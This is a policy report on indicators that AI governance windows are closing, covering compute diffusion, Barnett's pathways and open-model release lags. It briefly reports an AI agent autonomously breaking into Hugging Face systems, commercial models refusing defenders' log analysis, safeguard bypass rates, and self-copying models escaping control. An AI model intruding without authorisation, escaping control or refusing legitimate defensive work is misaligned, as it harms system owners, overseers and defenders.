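# Leading indicators that a window for governing a technology is closing

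## What a governance window is and what could signal its closing

A governance window is the period in which a specific measure to control a technology, such as a licence, moratorium, export control or recall, is feasible without excessive burden. It stays open only while certain conditions hold. For example, it may depend on only a few firms being able to make the technology, the equipment being too expensive for most buyers, or someone still being able to recall the copies in use. The window closes at a point of no return, after which nobody can make the measure workable again without excessive burden. A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that changes early enough before that point to act on. Spotting the closing point in time was a problem with encryption software, genetic engineering and drones, and is now a problem with artificial intelligence (AI).

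An AI model is much easier to withdraw while it runs only on its developer's servers than after the public can download it. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for every customer to comply. About seven hours after the directive arrived, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirmed that they were gone. The step was also reversible. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts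 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

If Anthropic had instead posted the models' files for anyone to copy, the same directive could have stopped the company from distributing more copies but could not have reached those already on other people's machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself, so it had no obvious motive to overstate the point.

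### Training, weights and compute

These files hold the model's weights. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and a weight is the strength of the connection between two units. During training, a program feeds the network a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights when the network's output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific survey guided by more than 100 experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

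Running a finished model (inference) takes far less processing power per use than training it. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run it without the developer's knowledge. They can also remove its safeguards by training it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model. Most of what people loosely call open-source AI is only open-weight, since developers seldom publish the training data and code as well.

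Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. It matters for governance because a government can count chips, tax them or stop them at a border, whereas copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. But training compute has become a less complete measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to refinements after the main training stage and to letting models compute for longer before they answer.

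The capabilities of a closed model can also spread through distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger one. Withdrawing the stronger model afterwards does not affect student models that already exist.

### One option, one actor

A governance window belongs to a specific governance option and the actor who would carry it out, so it makes little sense to ask whether "the window for AI" is open. The directive of June 2026 worked because Anthropic is an American company, and most other governments had no comparable power over it. The exact measure mattered too. The government had asked for a ban on foreign nationals, but the only version Anthropic found it could carry out immediately was a shutdown for everyone.

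The release of a model's weights closes some windows and leaves others open:

| Governance option | Actor | Model still closed | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Developer, or a government with power over it | Open | Closed |
| Watch for misuse and cut off the user | Developer | Open | Closed, except where the developer also hosts the model |
| Repair a flaw for all users | Developer | Open | Works only for users who install the repair |
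| Restrict the hardware that the largest models need | Government with power over chips or data centres | Open | Open while those models still need such hardware |
| Require tests before the next model comes out | Government with power over the developer | Open | Open |

People tend to overlook the hardware row. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial compute and expertise, and they conclude that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. A developer therefore loses control of a model the day it publishes the weights, but a government may keep some influence until the necessary hardware becomes cheap. One can try to measure how long that influence lasts.

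An open window means only that a measure is feasible, which is not an argument for taking it. In June, Anthropic objected that the government's concern seemed to rest on a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The measure was feasible regardless of whether the company or the government was right.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic account of why societies miss their windows. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Nordmann 2010, *A forensics of wishing*). Early on, a society could redirect a technology cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. The harm shows only after wide use, when change is slow and expensive.

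Collingridge calls what happens in between entrenchment, the growth of dependence on a technology. It is partly technical, because other products and systems come to rely on the technology and would have to be replaced along with it. It is also partly political, because firms, workers and users acquire an interest in keeping things as they are.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. The first is that a technology moves in a line from an early stage to a late one. The second is that the knowledge that matters is factual knowledge of consequences, which only use can supply. The third is that control comes from outside, typically from a government that adjusts the technology as an engineer adjusts a machine. Liebert and Schmidt doubt all three, because innovation loops back on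 itself, much modern research has a declared purpose that people can debate before any consequences exist, and researchers shape a technology from within. They also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This is the most serious gap for anyone looking for indicators, since an indicator is supposed to show when "late" begins.

Regulators have managed technological risks more successfully than the dilemma suggests. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats knowledge of a risk and the capacity to control it as separate conditions, and examines both over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and reduced car emissions afterwards. Car makers resisted, often successfully at first, but regulators caught up, in part because people already understood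 exhaust gases when the engines were new. The article also counts civilian nuclear power as a success of risk management, although Collingridge had seen it as the clearest case of the dilemma. Regulators and operators had built precautions into a small number of nuclear facilities from the start.

These cases show that entrenchment can make a measure harder to adopt for decades without making it impossible. A rise in dependence alone is therefore weak evidence that a window is about to close. However, the article counts late control as a success only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Its list of harder cases includes diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technological capabilities, a description that fits general-purpose AI better than car exhaust.

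Nordmann makes a more basic objection, that looking for the right moment to intervene treats the future as something people can design, when they can act only in the present. He would rather have societies try things, observe the effects and adjust. His objection applies more to forecasts of what a technology will do to society twenty years from now than to a count of how many firms can make a certain chip today, although using that count to predict a closing date is still forecasting.

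Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct later, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) sets out what this involves. Collingridge defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. He advised choosing options with low fixed costs, keeping alternatives alive and managing entrenchment as it grows. He also named warning signs that people can identify in a technology in advance: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to cases including nuclear power stations, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

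This advice gives reasons both for and against publishing an AI model's weights. Publication is almost impossible to reverse, whereas a closed model was withdrawn within hours. But Collingridge also preferred many small units to a few large ones, and open weights let people outside a handful of companies build and inspect AI. His warning signs are similarly ambiguous. High capital requirements make a mistaken course expensive to abandon, but they also limit the number of producers, and government licensing depends on there being few.

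Genus and Stirling admire Collingridge but find large gaps in his work. He wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but he did not explain how to identify them or how they would prevail against powerful interests. His preference for small, correctable steps also fits poorly with problems that call for fast, sweeping change, and they give climate change as an example. The same difficulty arises when a governance window is closing. If a measure will be impossible in two years, a series of cautious steps may use up the time.

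The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench ineffective rules and delay may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried mostly about technologies becoming entrenched, but rules can become entrenched too.

### Political opportunity is something else

Political scientists use a similar term, "policy window", in a different sense. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), used it to mean a brief period of political opportunity. A policy window opens when public attention to a problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, often after an accident or an election, and it may close within months.

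A policy window is open while politicians are willing to act, and a governance window is open while acting would still work. One can be open when the other is closed. A serious attack carried out with the help of an open-weight model might produce a large majority for recalling the model, even though nobody could recall it by then. The reverse is probably more common, where a measure would work but few people see any reason for it.

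### What an indicator has to do

A useful leading indicator must be measurable, change before the window closes, leave enough time to act, and rarely give false alarms. Whether any quantity meets all four conditions for AI is disputed.

Suppose a government requires export licences for a machine that only three firms make, all of them on its territory. If a foreign company starts ordering the specialised parts to build its own version, those orders are a leading indicator. The company's first sales in quantity of an equally good machine are a coincident indicator, which changes as the window closes. A fall in the three firms' share of the world market is a lagging indicator, because it appears only after buyers have switched. Unfortunately, data on market share are the easiest to obtain, and data on orders for parts are the hardest.

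How much warning is enough depends on the measure. Let *t* be the moment when the indicator crosses its alarm level and *T* the point of no return. The signal helps only if

*T* − *t* > *d* + *p* + *e*

where *d* is the delay before anyone sees the data, *p* the time it takes to reach a decision and *e* the time it takes to put the decision into effect. In June 2026 *e* was about seven hours. A new statute might need two years for *p* alone. An indicator that gives six months' notice is therefore a leading indicator for an emergency directive and useless for the statute, even though the data are the same.

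False alarms are harder to reason about in advance. A low alarm threshold gives officials more time to act but produces more false alarms, and each one can leave an unnecessary restriction in place and make officials slower to believe the next signal.

### The candidates for AI

Four technical quantities are the main candidates.

- Open-weight release: the time between the release of a closed model and that of the first open-weight model to match it, the release lag, limits how long control over the closed model's developer can keep its capabilities out of general reach.
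- Compute cost: as the price of the processing power behind a given capability falls, more actors can afford to train or run such a model, and a system that licenses a few large developers covers less of the field.
- Algorithmic efficiency: better methods reduce the training compute that a fixed level of capability requires, so that a developer can stay under a legal compute threshold and still build what the threshold was meant to catch.
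- Spread of the supply chain: advanced chips pass through chokepoints, steps in production that few actors control and others cannot easily replace, and an export control weakens as rival suppliers appear.

Growing dependence on AI, a case of what Collingridge called entrenchment, is a possible political signal that the window is closing. The more businesses, public services and state budgets rely on AI, the harder it is for a government to restrict it, even where restriction remains technically possible.

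## Models of how control is lost

The best-understood way for a governance window to close is for AI models of a given quality to become cheap to build. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021. The paper models how such falls in cost change who can build which AI systems.

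Costs fall because chips perform more operations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Suppose a developer invests *i* dollars. The hardware on sale that year turns the money into a compute budget, *h*(*i*), and the algorithms known that year turn the budget into a model with performance *p*:

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

As *h* and *a* improve over time, a fixed level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. A fixed investment also buys higher performance, so the richest developers can surpass what they could achieve before, which is the performance effect.

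*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, illustrates how a dangerous capability spreads using three actors: a large investor who spends heavily to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and an individual. Any model above a certain level of performance has "Capability X". At first, none of the actors can reach that level. The large investor can reach it after one round of efficiency improvements, the smaller company after a second, and the individual after a third. By the time the smaller company has X, the large investor may already have a more dangerous capability, Y.

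A government can therefore lose control of X while the same few companies stay in the lead. A licence for the largest developers would still cover Y, so the window for governing Y would stay open, but the licence would no longer stop anyone else from building X. An official who watched only the gap between the leaders and everyone else would miss the loss of control over X.

The illustration assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leading companies widen their lead because they have raised their spending faster than others and now keep many of their methods secret. The lead narrows when performance approaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and beyond that point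 extra spending hardly improves them, so poorer developers catch up.

Large investors are not always the first to develop a capability. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much training compute as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not have covered them.

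### How long a capability takes to spread

The access effect can be turned into a rough delay. Let *C* be the cost of a capability when it first appears, and let that cost fall by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years it is *C*/*r*^*t*. An actor with a budget *B* can afford the capability when this equals *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*)

For a capability that first costs $100 million, the delays are:

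| Actor's budget | *r* = 3 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 2.2 years |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of published estimates for algorithmic progress alone, and the lowest and highest values of *r* are the ends of that range. Cheaper hardware raises *r* further. If chips double in operations per dollar every two years, as Pilz and his co-authors report for 2006 to 2021, an *r* of 3 becomes about 4.2, and the first delay in the table falls from 4.2 years to 3.2.

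Because of the logarithm, a mistake about *C* matters much less than a mistake about *r*. If the capability actually cost $200 million at first, the delay grows by about eight months at *r* = 3 and by two months at *r* = 60, whereas uncertainty about *r* changes the delay by years. A statute that takes two years to pass would pass well before the million-dollar actor gets the capability at the slow rate, and almost a year after at the fast one. If the smaller actor also doubles its spending every year, the delay at *r* = 3 falls from 4.2 years to 2.6.

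The formula covers only cost. A team with enough money may still lack good data or the engineering skill that large training runs require. Secret methods also slow outsiders down, because their costs fall more slowly than the leaders' do. But someone who steals a model's weights, or legally downloads published ones, skips training and pays only to run the model. The delay in the table could then suddenly drop to zero, without any change in *r* to give warning.

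### Barnett's pathways

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers a wider set of causes. The institute's staff have proposed an international halt to dangerous AI development, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) sets out its terms. Barnett asks what would make such a halt impossible.

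Barnett has in mind a demanding governance option in which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Rival states would check each other's compliance. The plan concentrates on training because a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett says his analysis applies less to rules built on legal liability or company reporting, so the windows for those rules could stay open after this one had closed.

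He sorts fifteen pathways into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The ratings are his own judgements, not measurements.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance fails | – | States cannot track existing chips; states cannot track new production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Training thresholds erode | Algorithms improve; new methods appear, including longer computation at the time of use | Training spreads over many small clusters; research restrictions fail | – |
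| Catastrophically dangerous models exist | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model that can copy and sustain itself gets out | – | – |
| Restraint becomes politically infeasible | – | Society depends on AI; geopolitics shifts | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of enforcement lack credibility |

Knowledge and copied files are the hardest things to take back. Dependence on AI, the table's closest entry to Collingridge's entrenchment, has the milder rating of "difficult", which is consistent with the history of car emissions.

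The pathways also make one another worse. Untracked chips are a bigger problem when algorithms improve, because the same hidden hardware can train a stronger model. If the hidden stock doubles while algorithms become three times as efficient, the amount of training possible in secret grows sixfold. Similarly, a model that can do AI research weakens restrictions on that research. The restrictions are effective partly because few people can advance the field, so inspectors could interview them and notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. Interviews achieve much less once software can do the same work.

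Because of these interactions, the combination might pass the point of no return while each quantity stays below its own alarm level. Someone who watches one indicator at a time could miss this.

### The argument for acting before the signals are clear

Barnett concludes that "there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return". If he is right, looking for leading indicators is largely a waste of time that governments do not have. His argument runs roughly as follows:

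1. Governments may one day decide that they must restrain AI, so the ability to do it is worth keeping.
2. Some developments that would destroy this ability are irreversible, or nearly so.
3. Nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies.
4. Measures that would preserve the ability cost little today.
5. Governments should therefore take those measures now and not wait for clearer signals.

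One can accept the opening premise and still think that restraint would be a mistake today. The value of the ability to restrain AI development depends on how likely governments are to use it and whether they would use it well. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours keeping the option but warns that restraint could concentrate power, help authoritarian regimes gain ground and provoke a backlash. Restraint could also build up an "overhang", a store of progress that later reaches a society that has had no chance to adapt to it.

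The claim about irreversibility is strong for model weights. Even a developer that deletes a dangerous model cannot easily prove it, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The claim is weaker for hardware, since he accepts that governments with enough political will could undo the placement of chips in hidden facilities. It also needs qualifying for algorithms, because publishing a method is irreversible but a method known to only three companies has not yet spread.

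Barnett's argument depends mostly on the third premise. Given the evidence he offers, I think that premise supports less than he concludes from it.

He gives three reasons: nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much, nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and nobody knows how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. These are reasons to doubt that anyone can name the exact point of no return, but they do not rule out measurable changes on the way there.

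Barnett himself uses such quantities as evidence that the window is closing. He cites chip smuggling, growing numbers of chips in smaller countries and published research on training across scattered clusters. He also recommends that governments track hardware and capabilities so that they know when to act, which would be pointless if the tracking gave no warning.

Some pathways give better warning than others. New chip production is fairly easy to watch, because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Dangerous capabilities are much harder to watch, and Barnett notes that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, often miss important abilities and are hard to translate into levels of risk. His premise holds best for the arrival of a dangerous model and worst for the supply of chips.

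A weaker version of the argument still holds. When the date of closing is very uncertain, a government that wants to be safe has to set a low threshold for alarm and accept more false alarms. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and so on the premise that early measures impose little burden. Barnett asserts this premise without estimating the burden. The premise is probably true of reporting requirements and diplomacy, but limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, which he also suggests, would force universities and small companies to rent computing power from large providers.

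### Option value, and the cost of acting too early

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry that year showed that an irreversible step needs a larger expected benefit to justify it than a reversible one does if waiting brings information. The extra value of waiting is called option value.

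Suppose someone owns a valley and can build on it now, later or never, and building is permanent. The buildings will later bring either a gain of $60 million or a loss of $40 million, with equal probability. An owner who waits will know which before deciding and will build only in the good case, so the expected later value is half of $60 million, or $30 million. An owner who builds now must accept either outcome, for an expected later value of $10 million. The $20 million difference is the option value. Building now makes sense only if it earns more than that in the meantime.

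Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If *B*₀ and *B*₁ are the later benefits without and with the development, and E is the expected value, then

option value = E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁])

This is never negative. It depends on both irreversibility and learning, so it is zero if the owner could demolish the buildings for free or would learn nothing by waiting.

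Publishing the weights of a powerful model looks a lot like building on the valley, which supports Barnett. Option value requires governments to learn in time whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to restrain, but they could learn this without knowing when restraint will become impossible. Barnett's expectation that clear evidence will arrive too late therefore doesn't necessarily count against him. His doubts about benchmarks are a bigger problem for his argument. If tests cannot show that a model is dangerous, a government might make sacrifices to preserve its option and never know when to use it.

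The costs of regulation can be irreversible too. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) points out that a power company cannot recover what it spent on scrubbers if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Such sunk costs are a reason to delay regulation, even though the risk of permanent damage is a reason to act early. Pindyck cites work by Charles Kolstad showing that when a policy's cost is at least partly sunk, uncertainty can justify either more or less pollution today.

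In Pindyck's basic model, a pollutant accumulates, the harm per unit drifts unpredictably, and the government can pay a sunk cost to end emissions. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the government would act once this harm reached a certain threshold. With uncertainty, the best threshold is the ordinary one multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that shrinks as uncertainty grows. The government should therefore wait until the harm is 1.5 times the ordinary threshold if γ = 3, and three times if γ = 1.5.

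This is nearly the opposite of Barnett's advice, because Pindyck's government can always adopt the policy later, so delay only adds some pollution. Once a governance window closes, however, the policy is no longer available. Economists have tried to add such points of no return to these models. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweigh irreversible environmental damage in the models, and re-examines the result for a tipping point that policy can still avoid.

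The theory therefore favours early action where the measure is easy to abandon and the loss it prevents is permanent. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal on governing transformative AI, applies similar reasoning to institutions. It argues that governments should start building skilled staff and working agencies before they know which rules they need, because both take a long time to develop. Heavy restrictions are harder to justify this way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has required an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Hasty controls may also fail to improve safety. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare argues that a licensing process with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to make AI reliably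 safer, and that checks before public release miss the risks of models that companies use internally.

Early restrictions can also prevent people from learning whether the restrictions were needed. In the valley example, knowledge grows without anyone having to act, but much of what people know about AI comes from building and using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. Expanding a technology reveals its effects but cannot be undone, while waiting reveals some of them but delays the benefits. The firm in the model is more willing to take risks than society is, and it may know more than the regulator.

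An adaptive speed limit provably gives the best worst-case result. The regulator caps how far the technology may expand in each period, sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence comes in. The firm is free to choose any level of expansion below the cap. If a risk-loving firm goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying or expects to, and society benefits from its caution.

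Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026 and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. The proposed pause is a fair example of an early control with serious drawbacks, which governments were right to hesitate over, but it is weaker evidence about the option to pause later. Their speed limit also requires a regulator who can enforce a cap, so it doesn't help once too many actors can ignore one.

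### Using the delay to adapt

Governments face less pressure if control is only meant to buy time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that trying to keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors indefinitely would be ineffective and would threaten freedom. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Frontier policies can work for a long time because the most advanced systems continue to need enormous computing clusters. Fixed-capability policies are undermined by the access effect, in which a given capability requires less hardware over time, so enforcement has to reach more people and becomes more invasive and less effective.

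Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and governments could help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She would lengthen the buffer with better forecasts and modest delays to open releases. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also recommend adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion. They recommend it alongside controls because controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

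In Toner's view, an indicator of falling costs shows how long defenders have to prepare. It remains useful after blocking access stops being realistic, which is an advantage over Barnett's approach. But fast diffusion makes adaptation harder too. If a capability reaches actors with a million dollars to spend in 1.1 years, a programme to rebuild the computer security of hospitals and water companies may barely have started.

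Toner concedes much of this. She thinks society's chances are poor if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also accepts that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. And she excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, where she is far less confident that people could adapt as they went. Since that risk is central to Barnett's case, the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

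### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

A buffer helps only if defenders use it while attackers wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the possibility that withholding a model makes defenders wait while attackers proceed. A state agency or a criminal group may be able to steal the withheld model, distil it or use a comparable foreign one, which a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software often cannot do.

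In the model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate λ per year. The probability that a group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the weights are worth *q* to a group, publishing them at the start adds an expected *q*e^(−λ*t*) to what the group would have had by then.

In Commey's illustrative example, sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, the adversaries have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and the defenders a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publication would have helped the defenders more. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication would instead help the adversaries 3.7 times as much as the defenders. Opportunistic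 attackers, who have hardly any other source, gain almost the full value of the model whenever a developer publishes it.

To weigh these effects, Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, but casual users may not bother. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards are best in 43.6% of cases, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. Controlled access, for example, is best in 7.7% of cases when the inputs vary over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they vary over wide ones.

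The results on head starts are more robust because they depend on fewer guesses. A head start protects people only if defenders deploy their fixes before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and extending it forever barely helps. The length of a head start is therefore a poor measure of the safety it provides.

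The model's weakest assumption is probably that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. One open-weight release by a rival company can give both groups a substitute on the same day, and Commey acknowledges that the model rules out such common shocks. The model also takes the benefits and harms of each policy as inputs, so it cannot be used to determine whether withholding is right.

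Safeguards delayed defenders in one incident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. OpenAI's investigation identified one of its own internal research models as the main driver of the intrusion. Hugging Face staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines. This is a single case, and nobody has published the refusal rates needed to tell how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

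Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that a sound decision would need, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Release dates are public but only a partial stand-in, because a thief may have a model long before an open equivalent appears, and defenders may still be unable to use that equivalent long after its release. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it recommended running them on at least 64 specialised chips, far more than a small hospital is likely to own.

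## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer withdraw it, ban users or repair safeguards on copies that run elsewhere. The developer also can't screen requests to those copies with classifiers, which are separate programs. People can pass copies on, and nobody has a list of who holds one. This loss of control is permanent, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

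The main safeguard built into open weights is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but which fine-tuning can undo. Even before fine-tuning, it was inconsistent in the leading open models of 2026, both from Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about computer attacks but none of ten attack-development tasks presented without a malicious framing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the next model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

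Many users want a model that nobody can take back, because they can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it not changing. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

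Copies also spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. An attempt to recall a popular model would probably fail even days after its release.

How much time control over a closed model's developer buys therefore depends on the release lag, which several organisations have tried to measure.

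### Tests of cyber skills

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a specific security skill. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight need an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and a fixed limit on how much text it could process. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model that was five months older.

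A second test measured whether a model could carry out a 32-step attack by itself on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model released seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this test because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either the security skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The networks also have no active defenders.

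AISI concludes from these results that open models trail by 4 to 7 months on cyber skills. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag appears to be shrinking.

CAISI estimated a similar lag for GLM-5.2 on cyber, where the model matched a closed model from February 2026. But CAISI judged its overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the general lag six months. CAISI estimated V4-Pro's overall lag at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

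Lyptus Research measured models by how long a human would need for the hardest tasks they can usually complete. On 291 cyber tasks, open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review so far and covers research on software vulnerabilities up to early November 2026. It fits separate trend lines to the record scores of open and closed models on twelve security benchmarks. The open models' line trailed by about 8 months, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0 months.

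Another comparison uses documented cases of AI systems finding flaws in real software without human help. It measures the time from the first such system of any kind, including those outsiders could not use, to the first open-weight one. The lag was about 10 months for systems whose findings were mostly correct, and nearly 14 months for systems that matched an expert's accuracy. These are upper bounds, because people may use a model for months before anyone documents it. The estimates are also sensitive to individual sources. Leaving out the earliest source at either end changes the 10-month figure to between 8 and 16 months.

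### A general index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how long ago the best closed model was last statistically indistinguishable from that day's best open model. The average lag was four months. The open models were 8 points behind on the index, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

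Epoch uses a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one. The open model has to beat the closed one in only 5% of the simulated re-estimates that Epoch runs to allow for noise. Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty around both scores is several points wide, so Kimi may count as a match under this rule. If Epoch requires the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

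In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of about three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

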